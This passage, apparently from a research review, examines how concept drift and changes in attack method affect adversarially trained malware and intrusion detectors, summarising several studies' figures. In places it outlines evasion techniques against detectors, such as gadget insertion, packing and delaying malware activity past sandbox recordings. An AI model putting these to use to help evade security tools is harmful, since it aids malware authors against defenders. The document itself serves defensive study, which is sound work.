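Drift can even make an attack counterproductive if the attacker doesn't know how the detector has aged. In *When Adversarial Perturbations meet Concept Drift*, Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi (2024) studied this for network intrusion detection systems, using several years of traffic recorded at a real organisation with more than 300 hosts. They used a problem-space attack, which altered the malicious packets themselves. The attack was also "blind", meaning that the attacker had no access to the detector and didn't know that drift had weakened it.

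One study compared altered and unaltered versions of the same malicious traffic on 48 detectors, in one case covering 8 days and in another covering 4 years. The alterations lowered the detection rate under drift, although in some cases an alteration raised it.

For example, suppose a detector has learned to flag connections that send between 100 and 200 kilobytes. The old malicious connections sent 180 kilobytes, so an attacker could evade the detector by adding 50 kilobytes of padding. Newer malicious connections have drifted down to 80 kilobytes, so the detector misses them without any padding. If the attacker still adds the padding, the connections send 130 kilobytes and the detector catches them.

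The attack success rate doesn't count missed malware that an alteration exposes, because it covers only traffic the detector caught before the alteration. Suppose that after a shift, a detector catches 600 of 1,000 malicious connections. An alteration hides 150 of those 600 but exposes 200 of the 400 the detector missed. The attack success rate is 25%, yet the detection rate rises from 60% to 65%. When a detector misses more malware after drift, there is more that an alteration could accidentally expose.

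A defender can't rely on this protection, because an attacker who can test both versions will send whichever one gets through. Apruzzese and colleagues call the work exploratory and regard the combined effect of drift and alteration as an open problem.

### Adversarially trained detectors on later malware

McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, used a much stronger attack on Android detectors and also tested adversarially trained detectors. Their dataset has 224,965 Google Play apps published between 2021 and 2024, about 10% of them malware. They trained seven types of classifier on apps from 2021 or 2022, using three feature sets, and repeated everything with ten random seeds.

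Their attack inserts "gadgets", pieces of working code taken from harmless apps, into malware. The malware keeps its own code, so it still works. A reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and error, chooses the gadgets. In the black-box version, the program trains against a stand-in detector and then submits altered malware to the real one up to twenty times. The only feedback it gets from the real detector is whether the malware was flagged. The researchers knew in advance which features each gadget adds, so they could calculate an altered app's features without building the app.

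On malware from the year after training, this attack succeeded against undefended detectors 96.6% of the time when the stand-in had the same design and features as the real detector, and 78.8% of the time across all combinations of stand-in and detector.

McFadden and colleagues limited these tests to one year because drift would otherwise inflate the attack success rate. They attacked only malware that every classifier detected before it was altered, so lost accuracy alone can't explain the inflation. This is better evidence than KronoDroid's that undefended detectors become easier to evade with age, because the attack responds to the detector and uses only changes that a malware author could make.

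As a defence, the researchers ran fifteen rounds of adversarial training. In each round, they trained a new attacker against the current detector, added its successful examples to the training data and retrained the detector. These attackers were white-box, so they had access to the detector's score after each gadget they inserted. They found fewer new examples as the detector improved, so the researchers doubled the attackers' training every five rounds.

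They then attacked the hardened detectors on malware from the two years after the training year. The attack success rate was below 17% for both the white-box attack used in training and another based on the work of Pierazzi and colleagues.

This is strong evidence that adversarial training on source data gives some protection on target data. The 96.6% figure for undefended detectors is only a rough comparison, because it comes from a black-box attack and one year of later malware. But a white-box attacker knows more, and a longer test period allows more drift, so an undefended detector would probably have done at least as badly in the harder test. The training appears to have stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

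As in the study of Windows malware, the defended detectors were attacked only on later malware, so the results don't show how much robustness they lost, if any. Drift weakened the defence considerably if the attack success rate on malware from the training year was 2%, but barely if it was 16%. Two years is also short compared with KronoDroid's thirteen.

The low attack success rate also excludes malware that the detectors already miss, which attackers don't need to alter. McFadden and colleagues report a misclassification rate of 63.8% for 2022 malware in their black-box experiments. The rate was still 46.9% under a stricter rule for labelling apps as malware, which leaves out many ambiguous cases.

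Adversarially trained networks also appear in a benchmark that *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) uses to test its own detector. The benchmark has separate tracks for feature-space attacks, problem-space attacks and drift, and it disqualifies any detector with a false-positive rate above 1%. The winning DeepTrust detector passes each app through a series of differently trained networks until one meets a condition for deciding. It beat the next-best competitor by up to 266% under feature-space attack. Comparing detectors with one another helps in choosing one, but it can't show whether a particular defence has weakened with age.

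Updating a hardened detector can also weaken it. McFadden and colleagues tried active learning, in which people label a selection of new apps and the detector retrains on them. This recovered accuracy that the hardened detectors had lost to drift, but made them easier to evade. A likely reason is that the new malware entered the training data only in its unaltered form, so the detectors didn't learn to recognise versions altered to evade them.

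## Does a defence survive a change in the attack?

The attack can change even if the data stay the same, because attackers don't have to keep to the method or the size of change that the developer trained against. A defence may still partly work against larger changes of the same kind, but it may not work at all against a different kind of change.

### A larger budget

Li and colleagues trained a drift-adaptive Windows detector against PGD at one budget and then attacked it at another, using the same malware each time. The table shows how often an attack with a budget of 8/255 succeeded. They also trained every detector in the table on attacked target files.

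| Source files in training | Trained at 2/255 | Trained at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.9% | 79.5% |
| Attacked | 75.9% | 12.1% |
| Attacked (KL) | 86.7% | 15.6% |

The detector in the middle row of the 2/255 column let through 3.2% of attacks at the budget it was trained on. Quadrupling the attack budget raised that rate by 73 percentage points.

Part of that rise is unavoidable because a larger budget makes the problem harder for any detector. But the detector trained at 8/255 let through only 12.1%, so about 64 of the 73 points come from training against too weak an attack. Training moves the decision boundary out of reach of the training attack but gives little reward for moving it much further.

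Overestimating the attacker's strength is safer than underestimating it. Detectors trained at 8/255 generally resisted the 2/255 attack even better than those trained at 2/255, but their clean detection was about nine points lower.

The test attacks, including those behind the 3.2% and 12.1% results, also ran for 20 steps, compared with 5 in training. The extra steps did not break the defence when the attacks stayed within the expected budget.

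### A different kind of change

Li and colleagues also attacked each detector with the method it had not trained against. MalGuise succeeded 12.9% of the time against the undefended detector and between 10.2% and 15.0% of the time against the six detectors trained on PGD. PGD succeeded every time, at either budget, against both detectors trained on MalGuise.

They conclude that robustness does not transfer between the two attacks. The evidence is weaker for PGD training against MalGuise, whose success rates had standard deviations of 7 to 14 points across months, so a small benefit or harm from the training could have gone undetected. MalGuise training clearly failed against PGD, which still succeeded 100% of the time, though it may have produced a small improvement that would show only under a PGD attack with a smaller budget.

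MalGuise's low success rate also depends on the detector. On the same set of malware, Li and colleagues found that it succeeded over 90% of the time against MalConv, a network that reads raw bytes. They think their own detector does better because its image network, first trained on photographs, is insensitive to small local changes.

### Small changes everywhere or large changes in a few places

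PGD changes every pixel a little. MalGuise changes the program in a few places, so only parts of the image change, but those parts can change a lot. A model that resists one kind of change doesn't necessarily resist the other.

A 56 × 56 image has 3,136 pixels. If one attacker changes every pixel by 2 grey levels and another changes only 16 pixels by 28 levels each, both altered images are the same straight-line distance from the original, because 2 × √3,136 and 28 × √16 both equal 112. But the changes point in very different directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, is at most about 0.07.

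Suppose one detector's score is the value of a single pixel, and another's is four times the average of all the pixels. Both score a piece of malware 5 above the threshold.

| Detector | Drop when every pixel changes by 2 | Drop when 16 pixels change by 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Single pixel | 2 | 28 |
| Four times the average | 8 | 0.6 |

The single-pixel detector withstands only the first attack, and the averaging detector withstands only the second. A developer who trained against only one of these attacks would prefer the detector that fails against the other. Similarly, in Moayeri and colleagues' analysis, the best weights depend on whether the budget limits each change or the total of all changes.

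Real networks aren't this simple, and one network might resist both attacks. But training a network against one attack is no particular reason to expect it to resist the other.

### Cheap attacks as training material

Developers would like to train on unrealistic attacks because realistic ones are slow. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) report that PGD took 0.002 seconds to alter one malware feature vector, while AIMED, which edits Windows programs and checks in a sandbox that they still work, took 45 seconds.

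One study tested whether training on adversarial examples that take little compute to generate protects models against realistic attacks in three fields: Windows malware, network traffic from botnets (groups of hijacked computers), and text. For botnets, the training examples came from projected gradient descent (PGD), and the realistic attack was FENCE, which changes traffic features only in ways that real traffic allows. For text, the training examples contained misspelled words, and the realistic attack replaced words with synonyms.

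The table gives the share of realistically altered inputs that each model classified correctly. The last column compares the directions of the realistic changes and the changes that take little compute to make.

| Task | No defence | Trained on cheap attack | Trained on realistic attack | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% | 0.39 |
| Botnet: Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.88 |
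| Botnet: Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 100% | 0.97 |
| Botnet: Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% | 0.90 |
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% | 0.89 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% | 0.92 |

Training on PGD examples gave complete protection on botnet traffic, although none of the examples satisfied the rules that real traffic follows. On malware it gave almost no protection, and quadrupling the number of training examples to 6,000 didn't help. Training on a feature-space attack that followed known rules about the file format didn't help either, and left accuracy at 75.8%.

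Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that unrealistic examples help if they resemble realistic ones in direction, size and the features they change. On botnet traffic, PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the same feature, a count of bytes sent through one network port. On malware, AIMED's changes went in a different direction from those of the unrealistic attack and were far larger on average.

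This explanation doesn't fully account for the text results. The unrealistic and realistic changes had similar directions and sizes, yet training on the unrealistic ones gave only partial protection. A similar direction may be necessary, but it doesn't seem to be enough. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that the misspelled examples clustered in a few regions, while those from the synonym attack covered more of the space.

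The malware experiment also differed from the botnet one in its classifier and training. The malware detector was a random forest, which combines many decision trees and has no gradient for PGD to use. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore built the PGD examples on a separate neural network, added them to the data and retrained the forest once. The botnet detector was a neural network trained on newly generated attacks throughout. Some of PGD's failure on malware may come from the weaker training procedure used there.

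Another early study apparently found the reverse, both for robustness and for performance on unaltered files. Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) worked on detectors that read raw bytes, and made realistic attacks fast enough to use in training. According to *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024), they found that training on unrealistic attacks could provide adequate robustness but made the detectors much worse on unaltered files. Dyrmishi's malware detector gained no useful protection from training with PGD, and its accuracy on unaltered files stayed at 90.6%.

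### Features and classifiers matter too

Bostani and colleagues suspected that such disagreements arise because each study tests only one combination of data, features and classifier. They built a framework called Rubik to vary each of these separately, and trained more than 1,000 Android detectors over six months. The classifiers were neural networks, decision trees and linear support vector machines (SVMs), which classify an app by adding up its weighted features.

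The experiments used two feature sets and two realistic attacks. DREBIN's feature set is long and mostly zeros, while RAMDA's is short and dense. The PK-Greedy attack has full knowledge of the detector, and EvadeDroid has no knowledge of its internals.

A neural network with DREBIN features, trained on the realistic attack PK-Greedy, gained 63.6% robust accuracy against that attack but only 0.3% against EvadeDroid. The same kind of network trained on JSMA, an unrealistic feature-space attack, gained 59.3% against PK-Greedy and 48.4% against EvadeDroid. So training on a realistic attack can give less protection against a different attack than training on an unrealistic one.

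With RAMDA features, realistic training examples were more useful. Training on EvadeDroid protected neural networks and decision trees well against both attacks. It also gave a linear SVM 31.7% robust accuracy against PK-Greedy, compared with 0.5% when the SVM used DREBIN features.

Bostani and colleagues found that protection carried over when the training and test attacks changed many of the same features, which supports part of Dyrmishi's explanation. Two attacks are presumably more likely to overlap when there are fewer features to choose from.

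The effect of adversarial training on clean performance depended heavily on the classifier. Rubik measured this performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. PGD training cut a linear SVM's score with RAMDA features from 71.3% to 51.8%, while PK-Greedy training lowered it only to 70.9%. PGD training raised the score of a neural network with DREBIN features from 88.9% to 89.7%. Studies of different classifiers could therefore disagree about how much harm unrealistic examples do, but these results don't settle the dispute between Dyrmishi and Lucas, because Rubik tested neither random forests nor raw-byte detectors.

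Rubik's results also show that adding more unrealistic examples often improved robustness, which contradicts both earlier studies. Larger budgets helped less reliably. Very large ones gave DREBIN detectors little or no benefit and sometimes made them less robust.

To compare gains from different starting points, Bostani and colleagues calculate how much of the possible improvement a defence achieves:

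$$R_{\text{rel}} = \frac{R_h - R_v}{100 - R_v}\times 100$$

Here $R_v$ is the undefended model's robust accuracy under an attack and $R_h$ is the hardened model's, both in percent. The formula gives 80% for training on AIMED and 2% for training on PGD in Dyrmishi's malware results.

By the same calculation, training on attacked target malware with clean source files removed about 60% of MalGuise's successes in Li's cross-attack results. The effect of the PGD defences ranged from 21% fewer successes to 16% more.

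Some of Rubik's individual figures may be unreliable because the researchers fixed the random seeds instead of repeating each experiment. One decision tree's robust accuracy was 58.1% when trained with a budget of 50 feature changes, 18.8% with 55 and 49.2% with 60. The neural networks in the same comparison varied by less than three points, so the difference between 0.3% and 48.4% against EvadeDroid is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run.

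Most of the neural networks hardened with PGD on DREBIN features were less robust to EvadeDroid than to PK-Greedy, even though PK-Greedy uses complete knowledge of the detector. The edits available to an attacker can matter more than knowledge of the model.

### Six new attacks on the same images

Image researchers have tested changes in the attack on a larger scale. Besides shifts in the data, *OODRobustBench* includes six attacks that most of its networks did not train against, all run on ordinary test images. One is the training attack with larger changes allowed, and another limits the size of its changes using a different norm. A third changes colours, a fourth moves parts of the image slightly, and the last two limit how different the image can look, as measured by a neural network.

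On average, the new attacks lowered robust accuracy by 18 points for CIFAR-10 networks trained with a limit on the change to each pixel, and by 22 points for ImageNet networks. Shifts in the data had lowered it by 18 and 27 points. For CIFAR-10 networks trained with a limit on straight-line distance from the original image, the new attacks reduced robust accuracy by 42 points, while the data shifts reduced it by only 20.

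The 42-point loss reflects the size of the attacks as well as their unfamiliarity, because an attack in a different norm can also be much larger. Those networks were trained against changes with a straight-line distance of up to 0.5, but one of the new attacks could change every value by 8/255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so that distance can reach √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.7.

Li, Wang and colleagues found that robustness to the training attack predicted robustness to a larger budget or a different norm fairly well, with an R² above 0.7. It also predicted robustness to the colour attack. For CIFAR-10 networks trained with the per-pixel limit, it had almost no relation to robustness against the attack that moves parts of the image, or against one of the two attacks based on appearance. The colour attack may be the exception because, like the training attack, it makes limited changes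 across the whole image.

Results for individual CIFAR-10 networks suggest that robustness to new data is partly separate from robustness to new attacks. HE, like TRADES, is a variant of adversarial training.

| Network | Original images, training attack | Shifted images, training attack | Original images, new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust on source | 70.7% | 44.4% | 35.8% |
| HE | 53.8% | 32.4% | 46.2% |
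| TRADES | 52.6% | 31.6% | 26.5% |

HE and TRADES are almost equal in the first two columns, but on the new attacks HE is 20 points ahead and also beats the network that was most robust on the source. A developer who tested only for shifts in the data would see no reason to prefer HE to TRADES.

### Telling the two causes apart

When a defence fails on new malware under a new attack, either change could be responsible. Suppose the training attack gets past a hardened detector 10% of the time on source files, but a new attack gets past it 60% of the time on target files. The table shows three ways this could happen.

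| Files and attack | New attack to blame | New data to blame | Only the combination to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source files, training attack | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Source files, new attack | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Target files, training attack | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Target files, new attack | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A test that reports only the first and last rows gives the same result in all three cases. The middle rows are needed to distinguish them, which matters because training on the new attack may do little good if the change in the data caused the failure.

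Li and colleagues changed only the attack and kept the malware the same, so the change in attack caused the failures they found across attack budgets and attack types. The failures in Dyrmishi's and Bostani's experiments can also occur without a shift in the data. On TerraIncognita's wildlife photographs, the attack stayed the same and the change in data caused robustness to collapse. The studies of hardened malware detectors don't compare source and target files under the same attack.

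*OODRobustBench* covers the first three rows for images but never changes the data and the attack together, so it can't show whether the two losses add up, overlap or make each other worse.

A test that changes both the attack and the data is still informative if the defence holds. McFadden and colleagues' Android detectors stopped most attacks that used later malware, even when the detectors had not been hardened against the attack method, so neither change broke the defence, alone or in combination.

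With attacks on real programs, it can be hard to change the data without also changing the attack. PGD has the same budget for every image, but an attack that edits programs depends on what each program contains. MalGuise alters function calls, so if newer malware had more of them, it would have more places to make changes. Its success rate could rise on newer files even if the attack's settings and the detector stayed the same.

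## Which shifts matter most for security classifiers?

The largest measured losses come from disguised malware, new malware families and files from a different collection. Nearly all of these measurements count errors on files that no attacker has altered to fool the detector, so they don't directly show which shift weakens a defence most.

A detector's accuracy on new malware limits its robustness, since one that catches 10% of it before an attack can't catch more during the attack. But we can't tell from accuracy alone how easily an attacker could hide the 10% that the detector catches, or whether adversarial training would make this harder.

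A shift can weaken a detector by moving malware closer to the decision boundary, removing the signals the detector learned, or changing the scores of harmless files so that the operator has to move the threshold. The extent of each effect depends on the shift.

### New families and changes within old ones

A malware family is a group of programs that share code or an origin. In *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023) investigated whether Android malware detectors get worse because new families appear or because known ones change. They used apps from 2014 to 2018 and kept only the five largest of 177 malware families. They trained a linear SVM with DREBIN features on the first six months and tested it on every later month.

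For each later month, they also trained an "oracle" detector on the same training data plus half of that month's apps, and tested both detectors on the other half. They picked the three months in which the oracle's lead grew fastest and checked which malware only the oracle caught. In month 25, it was Airpush, a family already in the training data. In months 31 and 52, it was Airpush and Dnotua, a family that first appeared in month 31. Adding six months of Dnotua samples to the original training data greatly improved later detection, though some drops remained.

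To see how much each family had changed, they trained five more detectors, each on harmless apps and a single family. The training apps came from the first six months, except those for the Dnotua detector. The table shows the share of later malware that each detector caught.

| Trained on | Dowgin | Dnotua | Kuguo | Airpush | Revmob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dowgin | 84% | 1% | 94% | 1% | 2% |
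| Dnotua | 54% | 99% | 41% | 17% | 2% |
| Kuguo | 61% | 1% | 37% | 19% | 7% |
| Airpush | 3% | 0% | 3% | 51% | 3% |
| Revmob | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% | 100% |

Revmob hardly changed, and the detector trained on early Revmob apps caught every later one. The Airpush detector caught only about half of later Airpush apps. No detector trained on another family caught more than 1.2% of Dnotua apps. He, Lei and colleagues (2024) similarly warn in *Going Proactive and Explanatory Against Malware Concept Drift* that new families can reduce accuracy to near-random levels.

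But whether a family is new is only a rough guide to how hard it is to detect, since a new family can resemble an old one and a known family can change. The detector trained on early Kuguo apps caught 37% of later ones, which Chow and colleagues take as a sign that Kuguo evolved. Yet the detector trained on early Dowgin apps caught 94% of the same later Kuguo apps. Kuguo may have come to resemble Dowgin, which is also adware, or the first six months may have contained too few Kuguo apps to learn from.

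### Old features with new weights

The original detector missed Dnotua because it gave little weight to Dnotua's distinguishing features. Only three features affected the scores of the missed Dnotua apps. One was a web address for Google Tag Manager, a legitimate tracking and advertising tool, and another was a command that starts a background service. The third appears in over 99% of all apps. The first two features had average weights of about 0.7 and 0.6 in the original detector, compared with 42 and 34 in the oracle. Both were already available to the original detector, so catching Dnotua required only new weights.

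Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Is It Overkill?*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. They collected about 32,000 malicious and 279,000 harmless Android apps from 2015 to 2021, and retrained a neural network every month on the latest three months of apps. For one version they kept the 20,000 features chosen at the start of 2015, and for another they selected 20,000 again each month. A network they never retrained got worse, but the two retrained versions performed almost equally well, even though the number of distinct features seen in the apps grew from about 100,000 to 3.6 million.

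They repeated the test on Windows files from 2017 and 2018 and again found little difference between fixed and updated features. Without retraining, the F1 score fell by 17% early in 2018. But the dataset's developers had deliberately included harder-to-detect malware in the 2018 files, so time doesn't explain the whole drop.

By the end of 2021, only about 2,100 of the original 20,000 Android features still appeared in any app. Retraining kept the detector accurate, but it might not keep the detector robust, because an attacker needs fewer changes to evade a detector that relies on few features. The Dnotua oracle is an extreme case. An attacker who hid one web address and found another way to start a service would remove most of the evidence it uses. Neither group attacked its detectors, so this is an inference from the weights.

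### A 45-point drop on unfamiliar malware

Tran and colleagues report an even larger effect of unfamiliar malware, but their figure doesn't measure detection. They represent each Android app as a function call graph, in which each node is a function and each edge is a call from one function to another. A graph neural network classifies the app by repeatedly combining each node's numbers with those of its neighbours.

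They trained four such networks on MalNet-Tiny, a standard dataset with five classes of equal size. Four of the classes are broad categories of malware, such as adware and trojans, and the fifth is harmless apps. They then tested the networks on MalNet-Tiny-Common, a new dataset with the same classes but different malware. For example, the adware is Airpush in the training data and StartApp in the new test data.

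The ordinary networks represented each function only by how many connections it and its neighbours had. Tran and colleagues suspected this made the networks memorise local patterns in the graph, so they added metadata, such as the function's name, length and instruction counts, and a list of numbers that a language model computed from the function's code. The table gives each network's best accuracy across the ways they tried of adding this information.

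| Network | Familiar malware, ordinary | New malware, ordinary | Familiar malware, with function details | New malware, with function details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 85.7% | 48.1% | 95.2% | 60.3% |
| GIN | 90.4% | 47.4% | 94.9% | 61.6% |
| GPS | 93.5% | 48.2% | 95.3% | 56.9% |
| Exphormer | 93.3% | 48.4% | 95.0% | 57.0% |

GPS lost 45 points, the largest drop. But a network that labels a piece of adware a trojan counts as wrong here, even though a detector would still have raised an alarm. The share of malware that the networks mistook for harmless apps may have grown much less. (Random guessing would give 20%.)

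Tran and colleagues call the broad categories "families", so they describe the new test malware as unseen variants of known families. This can also mislead, because other researchers would call Airpush and StartApp, which share a category, two different families. In another category, the training malware is Kuguo and the new malware is Dowgin, and Chow's Kuguo detector caught 61% of Dowgin. The 45-point drop is therefore mostly evidence about new families rather than gradual change within one.

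Adding details about the functions helped more on new malware than on familiar malware, but it closed less than a third of the gap for every network. The two simpler networks, GCN and GIN, benefited most and outperformed the more powerful ones on new malware. Tran and colleagues think the more powerful networks fit the training data too closely. Malware authors can easily change some of the added details, such as function names, so a network that uses them could be more accurate on new malware but easier to attack.

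A second dataset, MalNet-Tiny-Distinct, contains categories that are absent from the training data, such as spyware. A network can't predict a category it has never seen, so these results come only after further training on labelled examples from the new categories. The ordinary networks then reached 95% to 98% accuracy, compared with 81% to 93% after the same further training on MalNet-Tiny-Common. These results show how easily the networks can learn the new categories, not how much accuracy they lose because of the shift.

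### Changes in harmless software

Chow's study also tested whether changes in harmless apps contribute to the decline. The researchers compared the ordinary oracle, which received both malware and harmless apps from each test month, with one that received only the malware. If changes in harmless apps mattered, the ordinary oracle should have done better. The two had nearly the same F1 scores, and the researchers concluded that changes in harmless apps contribute little.

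That conclusion may not hold at the false-positive rates operators need. The single-family detectors wrongly flagged between 0.4% and 3.8% of harmless apps. If newer software pushed another 0.2% of harmless apps over the threshold, the F1 score would barely change, but an operator with a false-positive limit of 0.1% would have to raise the threshold.

A higher threshold reduces the margin of all malware, whereas a new malware family affects only its own members. A test would need many recent harmless files, because a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces only about ten false alarms in 10,000 files.

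### Files from a different collection

Researchers get their files from app stores, antivirus companies and public feeds, which contain different mixes of software. *Breaking Out from the Tesseract* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) reports "striking discrepancies" in how well detectors perform on two widely used Android datasets from the same period.

In *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*, Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) trained several Windows malware detectors on EMBER and BODMAS, two collections whose files run up to September 2020. They reduced the 2,381 features of an earlier EMBER format to at most 384 and tested the detectors on four other collections. The table gives the results for a set of decision trees built with the LightGBM software, which was their best detector on the training collections.

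| Test files | AUC | Detection at 1% false positives | Detection at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held out from the training collections | 99.8% | 97.5% | 91.3% |
| TRITIUM (threats found in use in 2022) | 99.8% | 96.3% | 81.1% |
| INFERNO (tools that security testers use to imitate attackers) | 97.7% | 86.5% | 81.9% |
| SOREL-20M (a very large general collection) | 94.9% | 35.5% | 14.8% |
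| ERMDS (disguised programs from 2022) | 55.0% | 9.4% | 3.0% |

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen piece of malware scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless file, so guessing gives 50%.

Age doesn't explain the poor result on SOREL-20M, which covers roughly the same years as the training data. TRITIUM is newer but caused almost no loss in detection at a 1% false-positive rate. The choice of classifier also mattered, since another tree-based detector trained on the same data caught 54.6% of the SOREL-20M malware.

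The detector still ranked most SOREL-20M malware above most harmless files (AUC 94.9%). But enough harmless files had high scores that a threshold strict enough for a 1% false-positive rate missed almost two thirds of the malware. The threshold was already set to give that rate on the test files, so adjusting it again wouldn't recover the loss. The published figures don't show whether the harmless files scored higher than in the training collections or the malware scored lower. If the malware scored lower, its margin under attack has probably shrunk as well.

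This shift affects almost every deployed detector, because few organisations run the same mix of software as a research collection. It also complicates studies of drift. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) trained 30 Windows detectors on EMBER files from 2017 or earlier and tested them on files from 2019 to 2022 in a different collection, Speakeasy. The best detector's F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.78. Both the age of the files and their source had changed, so the drop can't be attributed to age alone.

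### Packing and obfuscation

A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a small piece of code that unpacks it when it runs. A detector that reads the file without running it then has little of the original code to analyse. Obfuscation is a broader term for rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but is harder to analyse. The ERMDS dataset contains programs obfuscated in their source code, in the compiled file or with a packer.

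The detector could barely separate ERMDS malware from harmless files. Its AUC was 55.0%, and it caught 9.4% of the malware at a 1% false-positive rate. Unlike on SOREL-20M, the signals the detector relied on were mostly gone, so no threshold would have worked well.

Yet the detector's F1 score on ERMDS was 83.7%, slightly higher than on SOREL-20M. This high score reflects the large share of malware in ERMDS. If 76,662 of the 106,891 files were malware, a detector that flagged every file would score 83.5%. The paper lists 76,662 as the number of harmless files, but the two counts are probably swapped, because a detector this close to guessing couldn't otherwise have reached 83.7%.

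Vieira and colleagues also trained detectors with ERMDS included. Detection was 96.9% on held-out files from the training collections, which now included ERMDS, so the detectors could learn to recognise disguised malware. But adding ERMDS made the LightGBM detector much worse on another shifted dataset, SOREL-20M, where its result fell from 35.5% to 6.0%. The researchers suggest that disguised files spread out the feature vectors within each class and narrow the gap between malware and harmless files, though they didn't measure this gap. If they are right, the detector would be easier to attack even on files it classifies correctly.

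Packing is closer to an attack than the other shifts, because a malware author can deliberately pack a file that a detector would otherwise catch. The ERMDS result still isn't an attack success rate, since that would require running the detector on the same programs before they were packed. Testing each program both before and after packing would show how many detections packing removes.

Attacks on already packed files are harder to study. Ponte and colleagues chose 5,000 unpacked programs for their attack tests because altering packed or obfuscated ones might have broken them, so their robustness scores don't cover the kind of file on which Vieira's detector did worst.

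### Sandboxes and real machines

A detector can get around packing by monitoring what a program does, since a packed program has to unpack itself to run. But the recorded behaviour depends on where the program runs. Researchers usually record it in a sandbox, an isolated machine that runs suspicious programs for a short time. A detector on an employee's laptop records the program running alongside other software while someone uses the machine.

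Malware can check for signs of a sandbox and do nothing if it finds them, or wait until the recording has probably ended. A detector trained on sandbox recordings may never have seen the behaviour it is meant to catch. Harmless programs also behave differently on real machines, because many do little until someone uses them. Moving from sandboxes to real machines could therefore remove signals the detector has learned and raise the scores it gives harmless software.

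An attacker may find it easier to change when malware acts than to search for small changes that cross the decision boundary. Suppose a detector learned from two-minute recordings in which malware contacts its server almost immediately. A version that waits ten minutes before making contact does the same harm, but a two-minute recording won't show the contact. Adversarial training would cover this case only if its perturbation budget allowed for delays as well as extra system calls.

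*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* notes that system-call counts may be more sensitive to the environment than static features. Training a classifier on KronoDroid's emulator recordings and testing it on the phone recordings would measure how much performance drops when the environment changes.

### Wrong dates and unrealistic class balance

Flaws in a test can hide a shift or make one seem to matter when it doesn't. *TESSERACT* (2018) describes a way to remove two such flaws from malware experiments, one involving time and the other the ratio of malware to harmless files. The method requires files with reliable dates and knowing what ratio is realistic.

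The time error occurs when training data contain information from the future. If researchers shuffled Chow's five years of apps before splitting them into training and test sets, Dnotua samples would be in both. The detector would learn to recognise Dnotua from the start, so the family that caused much of the decline would appear to cause no problem.

Dates can also be wrong. Ponte and colleagues found VirusTotal records for only 33% of the programs in their test over time, and only 7% of those records had a date on which the file was first seen. They used the timestamp inside each file instead and discarded dates that were clearly impossible. Malware authors can forge that timestamp, so some files may still be in the wrong period, which would make any change over time harder to detect.

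The class balance has no direct effect on how easily an attacker can hide a given piece of malware, but it can greatly change robust accuracy. Suppose a detector catches 60% of malware under attack and correctly passes 99% of harmless files, which nobody attacks. Its robust accuracy is 79.5% if half the files are malware and 95.1% if a tenth are. The detector is no more robust in the second case, and a test that reported the detection rate under attack would give 60% both times.

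Class balance can affect robustness indirectly if the operator chooses the threshold to maximise F1. A validation set with too much malware gives false alarms too little weight in F1, which favours a lower threshold. The deployed detector then produces too many false alarms, and raising the threshold to reduce them shrinks the margin by which malware exceeds it. Choosing the threshold by false-positive rate avoids this problem.

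### Shifts that attackers create

Most of the shifts described so far can happen without anyone studying the detector. Malware authors can also cause a shift by changing their methods in response to what gets caught. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* calls this adversarial concept drift and distinguishes it from changes such as Android updates and new kinds of harmless apps.

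An Android update isn't designed to push malware straight towards the detector's nearest error, as in Sehwag and colleagues' worst case. Attackers who test files against the detector have a reason to do exactly that, so a shift that looks small by most measures could do far more damage if they caused it.

*Adapting Under Fire* (Rivas, Saika and colleagues, 2025) simulated such a contest for network intrusion detection. The attacking program used reinforcement learning to alter malicious packets until the detector let them through. It could change header fields such as time to live, window size and whether routers may split the packet. These changes are meant to leave the attack working. The researchers removed network addresses and port numbers from the data so that the detector couldn't rely on them.

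A defending program then chose how to update the detector. It could train the detector on a random sample of the newest packets, on those the detector classified with the least confidence, or on a mixture of typical and unusual ones. It could also use the detector's confident predictions as labels. The program's reward rose with accuracy and fell with the amount of data used. Two or three updates, each with only 25 to 30 samples, raised accuracy by 30%.

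Each of the two datasets covers only five days of traffic, so nearly all the shift came from the attacking program. This makes the result closer to a measurement of robustness than the other figures here. However, it measures recovery from an attack the defender has already seen. An attacker who adapts again could undo the gain, just as a change of attack method can defeat ordinary adversarial training.

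Attackers may also target drift detectors, which some operators use to find files unlike the training data so that analysts can label them for retraining. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tested attacks on a drift detector and a malware classifier together. The attacks included evasion, which alters files to avoid detection, and poisoning, which plants misleading examples in the training data. The paper found that attacks on classifiers work differently against drift detectors. A file that fools the classifier may still look unusual enough to reach an analyst, so an attacker facing both has to make malware look harmless to the classifier and familiar to the drift detector.

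### Ranking the shifts

The table lists the clearest measured effect of each shift. The figures come from different detectors and use different measures, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Shift | Part of the detector most affected | Measured effect | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
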